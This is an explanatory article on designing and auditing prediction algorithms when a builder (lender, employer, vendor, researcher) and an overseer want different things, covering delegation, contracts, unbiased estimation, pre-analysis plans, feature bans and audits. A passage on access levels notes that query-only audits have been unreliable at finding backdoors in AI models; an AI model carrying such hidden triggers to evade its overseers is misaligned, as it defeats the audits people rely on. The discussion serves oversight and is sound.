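# Designing and auditing prediction algorithms when builder and overseer want different things

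## The builder, the overseer and what each can see

Lenders, employers and hospitals use prediction algorithms to help decide whom to lend to, interview or test for a disease. A developer fits the algorithm to records of past cases, and it then scores each new case, for example by estimating the chance that an applicant will repay a loan. Often one organisation builds the algorithm and another is responsible for its effects, and the two want somewhat different things from it.

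In consumer lending, for example, a lender wants the most accurate credit score it can get, because it earns a little on every customer who repays and loses a lot on every customer who defaults. Its regulator also wants accuracy, but may object to a score that is lower on average for one ethnic group than for another, or worry about loans that look safe in ordinary years and default together in a recession. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) models this kind of conflict mathematically, with two players. The *builder* (economists say "agent") trains and deploys the prediction system, and the *overseer* (the "principal") sets limits on the system or checks it.

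What the builder delivers is a *prediction function* f, a rule that takes a case's features x (income, past defaults, existing debts) and returns a score f(x). *Training* is the search for f: a computer compares candidate functions on past cases with known outcomes y and keeps the one that does best on a chosen yardstick, the *objective*. Normally the builder picks the objective. In the model it is an average payoff:

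builder's value of f = E[u(f(x), y)]

Here E is the average over the population of cases and u is the payoff on a single case. For a lender that approves everyone above a cut-off score, u is a gain of r if an approved customer repays, a loss of c if an approved customer defaults, and zero if the applicant is rejected. A regulator who fears recessions averages the same payoff only over what would happen in a recession. A regulator who cares about group differences starts from the lender's average and subtracts λ × (average score in the favoured group − average score in the other). A larger λ means the regulator would give up more accuracy for a smaller gap.

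The lender and the regulator can reach opposite decisions about a loan even when neither has made a mistake or hidden anything. Suppose a repaid loan earns $100 and a default costs $500. An applicant has a 95% chance of repaying in ordinary years and a 70% chance in a recession, and a recession comes one year in ten. The overall chance of repayment is 92.5%, so the lender expects to make $55 and approves the loan. In a recession, the same loan loses $80 on average, so the regulator would refuse it.

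The conflict looks much the same elsewhere. A hiring manager scores applicants on how well they will probably do the job, while the company also wants to avoid a gap between the average scores of men and women. A vendor tunes a medical screening tool on its own sample of patients, while the hospital that buys the tool cares about the patients who actually come through its doors. (Blattner and colleagues file the recession case under "model shift", since the parties want different predictions for the same people, and the hospital case under "covariate shift", since they want the same predictions but care about different people.)

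The overseer moves first and announces which prediction functions it will permit. The builder then studies the data and picks the permitted function that best suits its own aims. A sensible overseer foresees this, so it judges a rule by the function the builder will choose under it.

### Why disagreement alone would be easy

Laffont and Martimort (2001) point out in *The Theory of Incentives I* that incentive problems arise when conflicting objectives are combined with decentralised information, and vanish if either is removed.

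Suppose first that the lender and the regulator disagree, but the regulator knows everything the lender knows. The regulator can then write down the rule it wants. With the numbers above, a loan breaks even at a repayment chance of 83%, so the rule would be to refuse anyone whose chance of repaying in a recession is below 83%, and the regulator could check every decision against its own figures. Now suppose the lender knows more, but the two want the same thing. The regulator can leave the lender alone, because neither has a reason to lie or slack. They may still have to work out who should tell whom what, a problem economists studied in the 1970s as the "theory of teams".

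With both problems present, the builder can take advantage of what the overseer doesn't know. Laffont and Martimort split this ignorance into two kinds. *Hidden information* (or adverse selection) is what the builder knows and the overseer doesn't. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) list what this usually includes for an AI company: the choice of datasets, the model's architecture and weights, and the training procedure. *Hidden effort* (or moral hazard) is what the builder does, or fails to do, without the overseer seeing it, such as cleaning the records or looking for an equally accurate model with a smaller gap between groups. In practice the two are hard to tell apart. A regulator who finds a large gap in a lender's scores often can't tell whether no better model is possible with the data or the lender never looked for one.

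A third possibility is that both parties know a fact but no court can verify it. A contract that depends on such a fact is hard to enforce.

Complex models add a difficulty that the older theory mostly ignored. The overseer may have the same data as the builder and still be unable to understand the trained function f, because it has too many parameters to describe. Blattner and colleagues solve their model for this case. They assume that the overseer knows the distribution of the data as well as the builder does, and that its only disadvantage is seeing a simplified description of f. Giving the overseer the data would not by itself remove that disadvantage.

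### Delegation without payments

An overseer's simplest option is to rule out some choices and leave the rest to the builder. Economists call this *delegation*, where a better-informed party chooses from a permitted set and neither party pays the other. The theory goes back to Bengt Holmström's work in 1977 and 1984. Kleiner (2025), in *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World*, gives everyday examples such as spending caps for managers, price ceilings for monopolists and maximum tariffs in trade agreements.

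In an example with credit limits, the right limit for a customer, from the regulator's point of view, is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $10,000. Only the lender knows the right limit, and it always wants to set one $1,000 higher. The regulator's loss is the average squared error, with errors measured in thousands of dollars. If the regulator imposes $5,000 on everybody, it makes no use of the lender's knowledge and its loss is 8.3. If it lets the lender choose freely, its loss is 1. The best cap is $9,000, which reduces the loss to about 0.87. The cap binds only for customers whose right limit is above $8,000. Their right limits average $9,000, so the cap is right for them on average.

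Most of the benefit here comes from letting the lender choose freely, and that depends on the disagreement being small. If the lender wanted $5,000 extra, the best cap would be $5,000, the lender would hit it every time, and its knowledge wouldn't help the regulator. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, proved a general result along these lines. When the overseer can't promise payments, it only has to choose the permitted set, and an interval is the best set if the two parties' preferences are close enough. Intervals also tend to be used in practice, as Holmström observed and Amador and Bagwell (2013) repeat.

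A credit limit is one number, but a prediction function assigns a number to every possible applicant. Having many numbers to set can help the overseer in some cases. Kleiner recounts a result by Alex Frankel on many independent decisions, in which a single cap on the total gets the overseer closer to its ideal outcome as the number of decisions grows. In the example, the regulator would cap the lender's *average* limit at $5,000. A lender with thousands of customers would then lower each limit by about the same amount, which cancels its $1,000 excess and keeps the differences between customers. This works only if the lender overshoots equally for everyone. A lender that overshoots only for risky borrowers would meet the average but still lend too much to them and too little to the rest.

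Delegation without payments also gives the overseer few ways to reward hard work. The overseer can take options away but can't add anything, so a builder never does better than it would with complete freedom, as Kleiner shows mathematically. Tight restrictions can even discourage hard work, since a builder that isn't allowed to use what it learns has little reason to learn it.

### Contracts with payments

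The overseer can also use money to influence the builder. The standard model is Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole's from 1986. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Jean Tirole* (2014), the background paper for that year's economics prize, sets it out for a firm that supplies a public good. The regulator sees the firm's final cost but not how efficient the firm inherently is or how hard its managers tried to save, so it faces both hidden information and hidden effort.

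Under a *cost-plus* contract, the regulator refunds whatever the firm spends, so the firm has no reason to economise. Under a *fixed-price* contract, the firm keeps every dollar it saves, so it makes the right effort to cut costs. But a price high enough to keep a firm with costs of $100 million in business gives a $40 million windfall to a firm with costs of $60 million, and the regulator can't tell which firm it is facing. Laffont and Tirole propose offering a menu of contracts. The most efficient firms choose a fixed price and less efficient firms choose a contract that refunds part of their costs, so their choices reveal how efficient they are. The full menu is complicated, but a later result by William Rogerson suggests that simple versions do well. Under particular assumptions about effort costs and how efficiency varies across firms, a choice between one cost-plus and one fixed-price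 contract always captures at least three quarters of the full menu's benefit.

Overseers can't always use payments, mainly for legal reasons. According to the Academy's paper, regulators rarely have the power to tax or subsidise a firm that sells directly to consumers. A hospital can write payments into its contract with a vendor, while a lending regulator mostly has to rely on permissions and prohibitions.

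### Incentive compatibility and the revelation principle

With or without payments, the test of a rule is whether the builder does best by being honest and complying. A rule that passes is *incentive compatible*. Many fair-looking rules fail, and *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, Myerson's Nobel lecture (2007), gives an example. A seller values an object at either $0 or $80, and a buyer values it at either $100 or $20, each with equal chances. A mediator asks both for their values and, if the buyer's is higher, sets the price halfway between. A seller with a value of $0 who admits it sells at $10 or $50, for an expected profit of $30. He lies because, if he claims $80 instead, he sells half the time at $90, for an expected profit of $45.

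Myerson repairs the rule by making the lie less profitable. When just one side reports that it is eager to trade, the mediator lets the sale go ahead only five times in six, at $20 or $80 depending on which side is eager. The seller now makes $33.33 on average whether he lies or not, so he has no reason to lie. But one time in twelve, a sale that would have benefited both sides doesn't happen. Incentive-compatible rules often sacrifice some good outcomes in this way, and an overseer who insists on the ideal outcome may get false reports.

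The *revelation principle* shows that a cleverer procedure, with more rounds or better questions, cannot avoid this loss. Whatever people end up doing under a procedure, there is a rule that produces the same results and under which they tell the truth. Suppose that a regulator inspects "low-risk" models lightly, so builders of medium-risk models declare them low-risk too. If the regulator instead announced light inspection for both classes, medium-risk builders would declare their models honestly, and every model would get the same inspection as before. So if no rule under which people tell the truth achieves a goal, no other procedure will achieve it either. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) credits the principle with making many problems of institutional design solvable, and regulation was among its early uses.

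It assumes that the overseer will keep its word, because a builder who expects the overseer to tighten the rules after an honest report will keep quiet. It also assumes that the builder can report everything relevant, which is difficult when the builder must report a function that the overseer can't take in. Even then, truth-telling may be only one of several stable patterns of behaviour under the rule.

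### Levels of access

How much of this applies depends on what the overseer can look at.

| Level | What the overseer has | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes only | Decisions and their results, such as approvals and later defaults | Whether refused applicants would have repaid |
| Queries | The ability to submit inputs and see outputs | Most of the possible inputs, and how the builder trained the model |
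| A summary | A simple description of f, such as a regression of its scores on a few features | Whatever the description leaves out |
| Full code and data | Parameters, code, training data and records | Possibly an understanding of what the model does |

These levels overlap, since an overseer with query access can compute its own summary. It should trust that summary more than one the builder supplies.

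Auditors of AI systems use a different set of names. They agree that *black-box* access means only querying the model, but not on what *grey-box* and *white-box* access include. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses grey-box for a partial view of a model's workings, white-box for its full weights and internal activity, and *outside-the-box* for code, training data and company documents. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), grey-box access covers logs and prompts but none of the model's internals, and white-box access includes the training data. A regulator that demands "grey-box access" should therefore specify what it wants to see.

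Outside overseers usually have the kinds of access listed near the bottom of the table. *AI Forensics* describes the typical black-box investigator as an external regulator. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that the leading AI companies allow very little access beyond queries, and that the developer decides what outsiders get. Some companies, however, publish their models' weights.

An overseer who queries a model cannot try every input, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that query-based methods have been unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour. Singh and colleagues stress that chance also affects the results, so a model that fails on one sample of cases may pass on another. For example, if an overseer tests 400 applicants from each of two groups, with approval rates near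 one half, a true gap of 4 percentage points would vanish or reverse in the results about one time in eight.

In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg propose using outcomes to decide which builders must reveal more. Large disparities between groups, or errors that fall mostly on one side, would create a presumption in favour of further disclosure, which the builder could try to rebut. This seems sensible, since a suspicious pattern can justify a closer look even if it doesn't prove misconduct.

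An overseer has several instruments. It can restrict how the builder trains a model. It can write blunter rules that ban certain inputs, fix approval rates or require full disclosure. It can allow a complex model and judge it by a simple description, as Blattner and colleagues did with data on consumer credit. It also has to decide whether to check before training, before deployment or once outcomes are in, and bank supervisors have long compared a bank's own risk forecasts with its later losses. Where fees are possible, it can offer licences that only compliant builders would want to buy. If it can only query the model, it can test it as a black box and allow for a builder that adapts to the test. Whichever instrument it picks, it needs to confirm that the model it checked is the one in use, and that whoever did the checking doesn't depend on the builder for their pay.

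## Restricting which procedures the builder may use

An overseer can restrict how the builder arrives at a result without dictating the result. The simplest example comes from statistics, because the builder produces a single estimate instead of a whole prediction function. In *Optimal Estimation when Researcher and Social Preferences are Misaligned*, Spiess (2018) considers a researcher who analyses a randomised experiment, such as a trial of a job-training programme, and would like a particular answer, perhaps because journals prefer large effects. The researcher is the builder. The overseer, such as a journal or a drug regulator, sets the standards for the analysis and wants an estimate close to the truth.

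The simplest estimate is the difference in average earnings between people who were offered training and people who weren't. Researchers often adjust it for *covariates*, facts about the participants from before the experiment, such as age and past earnings. This can make the estimate more precise, since one group may by chance contain more people who already earned well. But a researcher who tries twenty ways of adjusting and reports the largest result will exaggerate the effect. The overseer could forbid adjustments, but would then lose the benefit of what the researcher knows about which covariates matter.

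### Fixing the bias

An *estimator* is the recipe that turns the data into an estimate. Its *bias* is the gap between its average result, over all the ways the random assignment could have turned out, and the true effect. Its *variance* measures how much the result moves around that average. For any target t,

average of (estimate − t)² = (average estimate − t)² + variance

The overseer's target is the true effect, so the first term on the right is the squared bias. Spiess assumes that the researcher also wants a small average squared distance, but from their own target. Suppose training raises earnings by $100, the researcher wants to report $300, and three estimators are available.

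| Estimator | Average estimate | Standard deviation | Overseer's loss | Researcher's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $50 | 2,500 | 42,500 |
| B | $100 | $80 | 6,400 | 46,400 |
| C | $250 | $30 | 23,400 | 3,400 |

With a free choice, the researcher picks C, the worst of the three for the overseer. If the overseer permits only unbiased estimators, A and B remain, and the researcher's first term is (100 − 300)² = 40,000 for both. Because the researcher can't change that term, they can only reduce the variance, so they pick A, as the overseer would.

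The rule works even if the overseer doesn't know the researcher's target. Whether the researcher wants an estimate of $300 regardless of the truth or one $50 above the truth, the first term is the same for every permitted estimator. The rule is similar to the cap on a lender's average credit limit, and Spiess draws on the same work by Frankel. Committing to an estimator means choosing an estimate for every possible dataset, and fixing the bias fixes an average of those estimates.

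Requiring unbiased estimators rules out some biased ones that an honest researcher could often use to get a more accurate result. Suppose earlier studies suggest an effect of about $100, the true effect this time is $120, and the best unbiased estimator has a standard deviation of $50. An honest researcher could report the midpoint between the unbiased estimate and $100. That adds a bias of −$10 but halves the standard deviation, so the overseer's loss, measured as mean squared error, falls from 2,500 to 725. But a researcher with the same freedom who wants a $300 estimate would average the unbiased estimate with $300, and the loss would be 8,725.

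Spiess proves that a fixed bias is the best restriction in the worst case, where the researcher has whichever target would harm the overseer most. The overseer chooses the bias in advance, and would set it near zero if they had little idea of the likely effect. The theorem doesn't account for how common slanted researchers are, so an overseer who believed that most researchers were honest might reasonably prefer a looser rule.

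### Why the permitted estimators split the sample

Nobody knows the true effect, so the overseer can't check for bias by comparing estimates with it. The overseer has to examine how the researcher calculates an estimate to tell whether the estimator is unbiased.

Spiess gives the example of a single worker who would earn $1,190 if offered training and $1,080 if not, so the offer raises his earnings by $110. A coin toss decides whether he gets the offer, and the researcher sees only one of the two amounts. One unbiased estimate of the effect is twice his earnings if he got the offer, and minus twice his earnings if he didn't. That gives $2,380 or −$2,160, which average to $110, but the standard deviation is $2,270.

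The researcher can improve on this by guessing the worker's earnings and subtracting the guess before doubling. With a guess of $1,100, the two possible estimates become $180 and $40. They still average $110, and the standard deviation falls to $70. Even a terrible guess of $5,000 would give −$7,620 or $7,840, which also average $110. The guess lowers the estimate if the coin lands one way and raises it by the same amount if it lands the other way, so it cancels on average.

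This works only if the guess doesn't depend on how the coin landed. If the researcher guessed $1,000 when the worker got training and $1,160 when he didn't, the estimates would be $380 and $160, which average $270. Using the worker's observed earnings causes a similar problem, because the earnings partly reveal the coin toss. The safe procedure is therefore to base each worker's guess on his own covariates and on data from *other* workers, and then average the estimates over everyone.

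Spiess also proves that when each person's chance of treatment is known and assignments are independent, every estimator that is unbiased whatever the outcomes can be written in this leave-one-out form. (If the experiment fixes the number of people treated, everybody else's assignments reveal the last person's, so the researcher has to leave out two people at a time.) Ordinary linear regression doesn't have this form, because it fits each person's own outcome. Its bias can disappear in large samples if the researcher sets up the regression carefully, but may persist when there are many covariates.

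In practice, a researcher could split the workers into five groups, train a prediction model on four of them, use it to guess earnings in the fifth, and repeat until every group has been left out once. The model can be as complex as the researcher likes. The ideal guess in the example is $1,135, halfway between the worker's two possible earnings, so a researcher who wants a low variance needs good predictions, which machine learning is well suited to producing. In small samples, the best prediction is the best guess only under an extra condition, which Spiess added after finding a mistake in an earlier draft. If the model is bad, the estimate gets noisier but stays unbiased. The overseer can judge how noisy the estimate is from the prediction errors on the left-out workers, without understanding the model.

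In the lecture slides *Econometrics with Misaligned Preferences*, Spiess (2023) describes this as delegation at two levels. The overseer restricts which estimators the researcher may use, and the researcher then sets an objective for a learning algorithm. Sample splitting protects the estimate from mistakes at both levels.

The overseer still has to know that the researcher left the data out. A researcher who has seen the whole dataset can't credibly promise that a guess ignores part of it. One solution is to commit to an algorithm before the data arrive, and another is to control who sees which data. For example, two researchers could each receive half of the data and build the model that adjusts the other half. Each can explore their own half freely, and if their prediction methods are good enough, the result is about as precise in large samples as any standard method could achieve. Even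 a lone researcher can improve on a rigid plan by exploring one part of the data and using what they learn to adjust the rest.

### Plans filed before the data arrive

In a *pre-analysis plan*, a researcher states, before seeing the data, how they will analyse it. Kasy and Spiess (2024), in *Optimal Pre-Analysis Plans*, ask why such plans are needed. In their model, an analyst can leave results out but can't falsify them, and the overseer can't tell whether a missing result was ever available. For example, a drug company that reports one trial may have run only one, or may have hidden another that went badly.

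In Kasy and Spiess's main example, two trial sites each produce a noisy measure of the same effect. The overseer wants at most a 5% chance of declaring that a useless treatment works. Suppose the overseer takes the analyst's report at face value and applies the usual 5% test. If both sites ran, the analyst can report the first, the second or both, whichever looks best, and the chance of a false positive rises to about 11%. With ten possible sites, they find that it is close to 50%.

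The overseer could instead refuse to declare success unless every possible site reports. This prevents cherry-picking, but some sites never start, so even good treatments would usually fail. In the paper's example with ten sites, the chance of success stays below 5% for a treatment that works. Relying only on the site most likely to report does better, but ignores the data from the other sites.

A plan solves most of this problem. The analyst knows which sites are running and names them before seeing any results. The overseer then combines the results from those sites and does not declare success if any are missing. The false-positive rate is exactly 5%, and the test detects real effects much more often than the best test without a plan. More generally, Kasy and Spiess show that the overseer can let the analyst choose any valid test of the full data in advance, as long as the overseer assumes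 the worst about any data the analyst leaves out.

The timing matters because an analyst who had already seen the data would send whichever message led to approval. In the model, the overseer then couldn't use the analyst's expertise at all. If the two wanted the same thing, they wouldn't need a plan. An earlier version of the theory, *Rationalizing Pre-Analysis Plans* (Kasy and Spiess, 2022), adds that plans help most when the analyst has many choices and reporting results is burdensome. When the analyst has few choices and little private information, the overseer may be better off without a plan.

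The same approach could work for a vendor that tests a medical screening tool at ten hospitals and advertises only the best three results. A buyer could ask the vendor to name the hospitals before testing, then count any missing result as a failure. The vendor could still invent results, a possibility the model excludes by assumption.

### Writing the overseer's aims into training

These rules don't change the builder's aims, but they remove the reward for acting on them. More directly, the overseer could dictate the objective that the computer optimises during training. If missing a case of pneumonia is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, it seems natural to make a missed case count 99 times as much in the *loss function*, the formula that scores a model's errors.

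Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, tested this and found that it can backfire. They compared two ways of using the same weights. In *weighted training*, the weights go into the loss function. In *ex post weighting*, the computer trains with an ordinary loss function that ignores the weights, and a formula adjusts the predictions afterwards. With two possible diagnoses and an estimated pneumonia risk of q, the formula is

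adjusted prediction = 99q / (99q + 1 − q)

A patient with a 1% risk gets an adjusted prediction of 50%, so a doctor who acts on anything above 50% will treat every patient with a risk above 1%. The 1% cut-off is right when a missed case is 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

The first application used 91,324 chest X-rays, each labelled with one disease or with none. Autor and colleagues trained a 121-layer neural network to tell the diseases apart. They repeated the experiment with extra weight on each of four diseases in turn, and also with every category weighted by its rarity. The second application used two standard collections of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a vision transformer, a more recent type of neural network. They put the extra weight on the category that was hardest to recognise, which was cats in CIFAR-10 and maple trees in CIFAR-100. They trained each version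 five times and scored both methods on separate test images with the weighted loss, which weighted training is meant to minimise.

| Extra weight on | Weighted loss, weighted training | Weighted loss, ex post weighting | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% |
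| Infiltration (a shadow on the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% |
| Rare categories (X-rays) | 0.723 | 0.696 | 3.7% |
| Cats | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27.3% |
| Maple trees | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15.4% |

Ex post weighting had the lower average loss every time. Its worst run also had a lower loss than the best run of weighted training, except for infiltration. The differences were smaller for the final classifications, where a change in a probability matters only if it changes the decision. A weighted score for correct classifications rose by 5.8% for pneumonia and 2.3% for pneumothorax, but didn't change for cardiomegaly or infiltration.

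Autor and colleagues explain the result by separating two parts of training. The computer *learns* how likely each diagnosis is from the image, and it *chooses* what to output given those probabilities. The weights give the right incentive for choosing but can weaken the incentive to learn. In the formula above, a patient with a 10% risk gets an output of 92% and a patient with a 50% risk gets 99%. Because both outputs are so high, there is little to gain from telling the patients apart. Suppose the computer finds a pattern that splits a group of patients with a 30% risk into two equal halves, with risks of 10% and 50%. Using the pattern reduces the ordinary loss for the group by 17%, but the weighted loss by only 11%. Making all the weights larger doesn't help, because engineers would have to take correspondingly smaller steps in training.

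In theory, weighting can increase the reward for learning when risks are very low or very high, so it doesn't always hurt. Autor and colleagues allow that weighted training might do better on tasks where the early learning is easy. The experiments don't show that weaker incentives caused the difference. Pneumonia made up 0.3% of the training images, so giving those images a weight of 99 put almost a quarter of the total weight on roughly 200 X-rays, which alone could make training less reliable. Autor and colleagues reject a related statistical explanation because weighted training beat unweighted training when they left the unweighted predictions unadjusted. But unadjusted predictions would do badly on a weighted test however much the model had learned, so this comparison doesn't rule out that explanation.

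Whatever the cause, an overseer who cares more about some errors than others should be wary of requiring builders to weight errors the same way in training. It can instead ask for accurate probabilities and set the cut-off itself, which also lets it change the weighting later without retraining the model. Autor and colleagues point to a similar finding in fairness research, that equity aims are often better handled after training. The benefit would probably be small for a credit score that only separates repayment from default, since earlier work by three of the four researchers found only small effects when a model chose between pneumonia and no pneumonia.

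Their experiments also had no self-interested builder. The engineers shared the doctors' aims, and the only "agent" was the learning algorithm. A lender told to adjust its scores after training could still choose its data and features to suit itself. Ex post weighting is therefore a better way to carry out an agreed aim, but it doesn't make the builder share that aim.

### From one estimate to a whole prediction function

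Spiess's method handles a self-interested builder, but it relies on the researcher knowing the odds of treatment, so that the guesses cancel. These odds may differ between people. When they are unknown, the researcher has to estimate them too, and an unbiased estimate may be impossible without strong assumptions.

Researchers can have a lot of freedom to steer a result even when their procedure involves no randomness. Economists, for example, use *structural models* to estimate quantities such as how much it costs a firm to change its prices. They often fit these models by choosing a few *moments*, such as averages and variances, that the model has to reproduce. *The Incredible Flexibility of Moment Matching* (2026) proves that a suitable choice of moments can make any value of a parameter the unique answer, and in many cases the estimate looks almost as precise as one from standard methods.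 An overseer who looked only at the reported precision would have little warning that the researcher had steered the result. The paper suggests restricting the choice of moments, requiring researchers to justify it, or having them commit to it in advance.

The method also relies on the researcher wanting a particular estimate. A researcher who is checking for a problem but hopes not to find one may prefer a noisy estimate, since noise makes the problem harder to detect. Unbiasedness doesn't prevent this. The published version, Spiess (2025), therefore says that unbiasedness "can align" the researcher's preferences with the overseer's.

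A lender usually owns the data used to build its scoring model and has already seen all of it, so the overseer can't check afterwards that the lender left some cases out of training. The overseer would have to collect or hold back cases of its own. Those cases would allow a fair test of the model's accuracy, but they wouldn't make the lender want the same model as the overseer.

More fundamentally, the experiment needs only a final estimate, in which the errors in individual guesses cancel, whereas a lender uses each guess to decide on an applicant. Suppose half of all applicants repay 95% of the time and the other half 85% of the time. A model that gives everyone a score of 90% is right on average, and so is a model that gives the first group 85% and the second 95%. Requiring the average to be correct therefore leaves the lender free to choose which applicants its errors affect. The regulator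 could require correct averages within smaller groups, but twenty yes-or-no features already produce more than a million types of applicant, most of which the lender will never have seen.

The method is still useful when the overseer needs only one number about a model. A hospital could randomly choose which patients a vendor's tool screens, and let the vendor use a sample-splitting procedure to estimate the tool's effect on missed diagnoses. The vendor could use any prediction method to make the estimate more precise, and the hospital wouldn't need to understand that method or the tool.

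## Banning inputs, fixing approval rates and requiring full disclosure

Regulators who worry about discrimination often start by restricting a model's inputs. For instance, they forbid lenders to use race or sex, or employers to ask about criminal records, and leave the rest to the builder. In *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) examine when such bans make sense. They first work out what an overseer would do if it built the model itself, then what changes when private firms build it.

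### What the overseer would build for itself

Take an employer with fewer jobs than applicants, where the applicants belong to either an advantaged or a disadvantaged group. The overseer wants productive hires, but it values output from the disadvantaged group more highly. It chooses whom to hire so as to maximise

sum over everyone hired of (group weight × expected output)

If the overseer gives output a weight of 1 for advantaged applicants and 1.25 for disadvantaged applicants, a disadvantaged applicant with an expected output of 60 is worth as much to the overseer as an advantaged applicant with 75. So the overseer estimates everybody's output and sets a lower cut-off for the disadvantaged group, such as 60 when the cut-off for the advantaged group is 75.

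The overseer's concern for equity affects only the cut-offs. To apply them well, the overseer needs the best possible estimate of each person's output, so it trains the model on every informative feature, including group membership. Rambachan and colleagues call this *equity irrelevance*, because the overseer trains the same model however much it cares about equity. The overseer also has no reason to prefer a simple model to a more accurate complex one.

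This remains true when the data are biased. Suppose the computer learns from performance reviews, and managers' reviews understate the output of disadvantaged workers by 10 points. An overseer that knows this can add 10 points to those workers' predictions afterwards. It would throw the reviews away only if it thought they revealed nothing about output. But the overseer can't learn the size of the bias from the reviews, however many it has, so the size of the correction depends on what it already believes.

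Much computer-science research on fairness instead builds a fairness condition into training. Rambachan and colleagues object that popular conditions often contradict one another, and that a model can satisfy one and still lead to unequal outcomes. Their argument, like Autor and colleagues' experiments with weighted errors, supports getting accurate predictions first and applying value judgements afterwards.

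### The flexibility trade-off

When private firms do the hiring, some rank applicants by expected output alone. Others discriminate, which in the model means counting a disadvantaged worker's output at less than its full value. The overseer can't tell which firms discriminate or which features predict output at each firm. It can only set a single list of permitted features for all firms.

If the overseer bans group membership as an input, a discriminating firm can still guess it from other features. Suppose that 10% of applicants from the north of a city and 80% of those from the south belong to a disadvantaged group, and that the firm values that group's output at half its actual worth. A southern applicant with an expected output of 100 is worth 100 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 60 to the firm. A northern applicant with an expected output of 70 is worth 70 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 66.5, so the firm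 hires the northerner despite the lower expected output.

Where a person lives is unrelated to output at this firm, so the overseer would like to ban postcodes. But at a firm that sends workers out to emergency repairs, living nearby may make someone more productive, and a ban would make an honest firm's hiring less accurate. Rambachan and colleagues call this the *flexibility trade-off*. Each extra feature can improve honest firms' predictions but also gives discriminating firms another way to screen people out. They prove that some discrimination remains even under the best list of permitted features if the discriminating firms' preferences are strong enough to change how they rank people.

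In the model, a discriminating firm does no harm if it can use only the features that predict output. Suppose the only such feature is a certificate. Applicants who have it produce 100 on average and 30% of them are disadvantaged, while those without it produce 70 and 60% are disadvantaged. The discriminating firm values the two types at 85 and 49, so it ranks them in the same order as an honest firm would. However, the overseer doesn't know which features predict output for each firm.

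### What full disclosure adds

If firms use algorithms, the overseer can demand to see how they work. Rambachan and colleagues consider an *algorithmic audit*, in which a firm discloses its data, its training procedure and its decision rule. The overseer can then check whether postcodes predict output at that firm. The overseer permits postcodes at the repair firm, bans them at the other, and bans group membership at both. Discriminating firms then hire the same people as honest firms with the same prediction function, and the model's measure of discrimination falls to zero.

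Disclosing only the decision rule achieves nothing in the model. The overseer would see that a firm marks down southern applicants, but not whether it does so because postcodes predict output or because they predict group membership. Auditing a human recruiter has the same problem, since nobody can inspect the data and calculations behind a hunch. For this reason, Rambachan and colleagues argue that algorithms could reduce discrimination compared with human decisions if regulators can audit them fully. In *Interventions Against Machine-Assisted Statistical Discrimination*, Zhu (2023) similarly argues that regulators who can verify a machine's predictions can make their rules depend on those predictions. This gives them options beyond affirmative action, which doesn't use information about the decision-maker's beliefs.

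The overseer wants group membership in the model when it builds the model itself, but bans its use when firms are the builders, because Rambachan and colleagues give the overseer a narrower aim in the second case. There, it wants only to stop discrimination and accepts whatever an honest firm would do. An overseer that also wanted to hire more people from the disadvantaged group would need different cut-offs for the two groups, and a firm that can't use group membership can't apply them.

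Their result also depends on the assumption that features associated with lower output are more common in the disadvantaged group, as with the certificate. The opposite can happen. At a sales firm, workers who speak a second language might produce 100 and those who don't might produce 70, while 80% of the speakers and 10% of the others are disadvantaged. The discriminating firm would value the speakers at 60 and the others at 66.5, so it would prefer the less productive group even though it uses only a feature that predicts output. An overseer with full disclosure could prevent this by requiring firms to hire in order of predicted output. This is a stronger power than banning features, and probably a better use of the disclosed information.

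Rambachan and colleagues also assume that firms with the same kind of applicants and jobs share one true prediction function, and that an audit reveals it exactly. Real firms learn from limited samples. If a firm tests 200 useless features at the usual 5% level, about ten will appear to predict output by chance, and a discriminating firm could keep whichever of these screens out the most applicants from the disadvantaged group. Rambachan and colleagues set this problem aside. An overseer could reduce the problem by testing the features on new cases, if it can get them.

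Full disclosure is also hard to get, and an overseer that gets it may still not understand a complex function. In the theoretical model, an audit simply reveals which features matter. Disclosure therefore seems most promising for hiring or credit prediction algorithms with a manageable number of named features.

### When the parties disagree about what to predict

Everything so far assumes that the firm and the overseer want to predict the same outcome. Rambachan and colleagues say that this assumption matters and that their model doesn't cover cases where the two disagree. Their example of a disputed outcome is the health algorithm studied in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019).

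Health systems use algorithms of this kind to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. At the hospital in the study, patients with the top 3% of risk scores qualified automatically. The algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care as a stand-in for how ill the patient would be. But because access to care is unequal, less is spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. As a result, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

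More accurate predictions of cost wouldn't have solved this. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one will cost $10,000 because he sees specialists regularly and the other $6,000 because she struggles to get appointments. A perfect prediction of cost would rank him above her. An audit would show that the algorithm predicts cost and that each feature helps it do so, and under Rambachan and colleagues' rule the overseer would permit them all. The overseer has to object to the choice of cost as the outcome, which a list of permitted features doesn't address.

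In this case the builder agreed to change the outcome its algorithm predicted. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the builder confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a version that combined predictions of cost and health, which cut the bias by 86% on one measure. This suggests that the builder had little stake in predicting cost alone. An insurer that pays the bills might have refused, and could have argued truthfully that its model was accurate.

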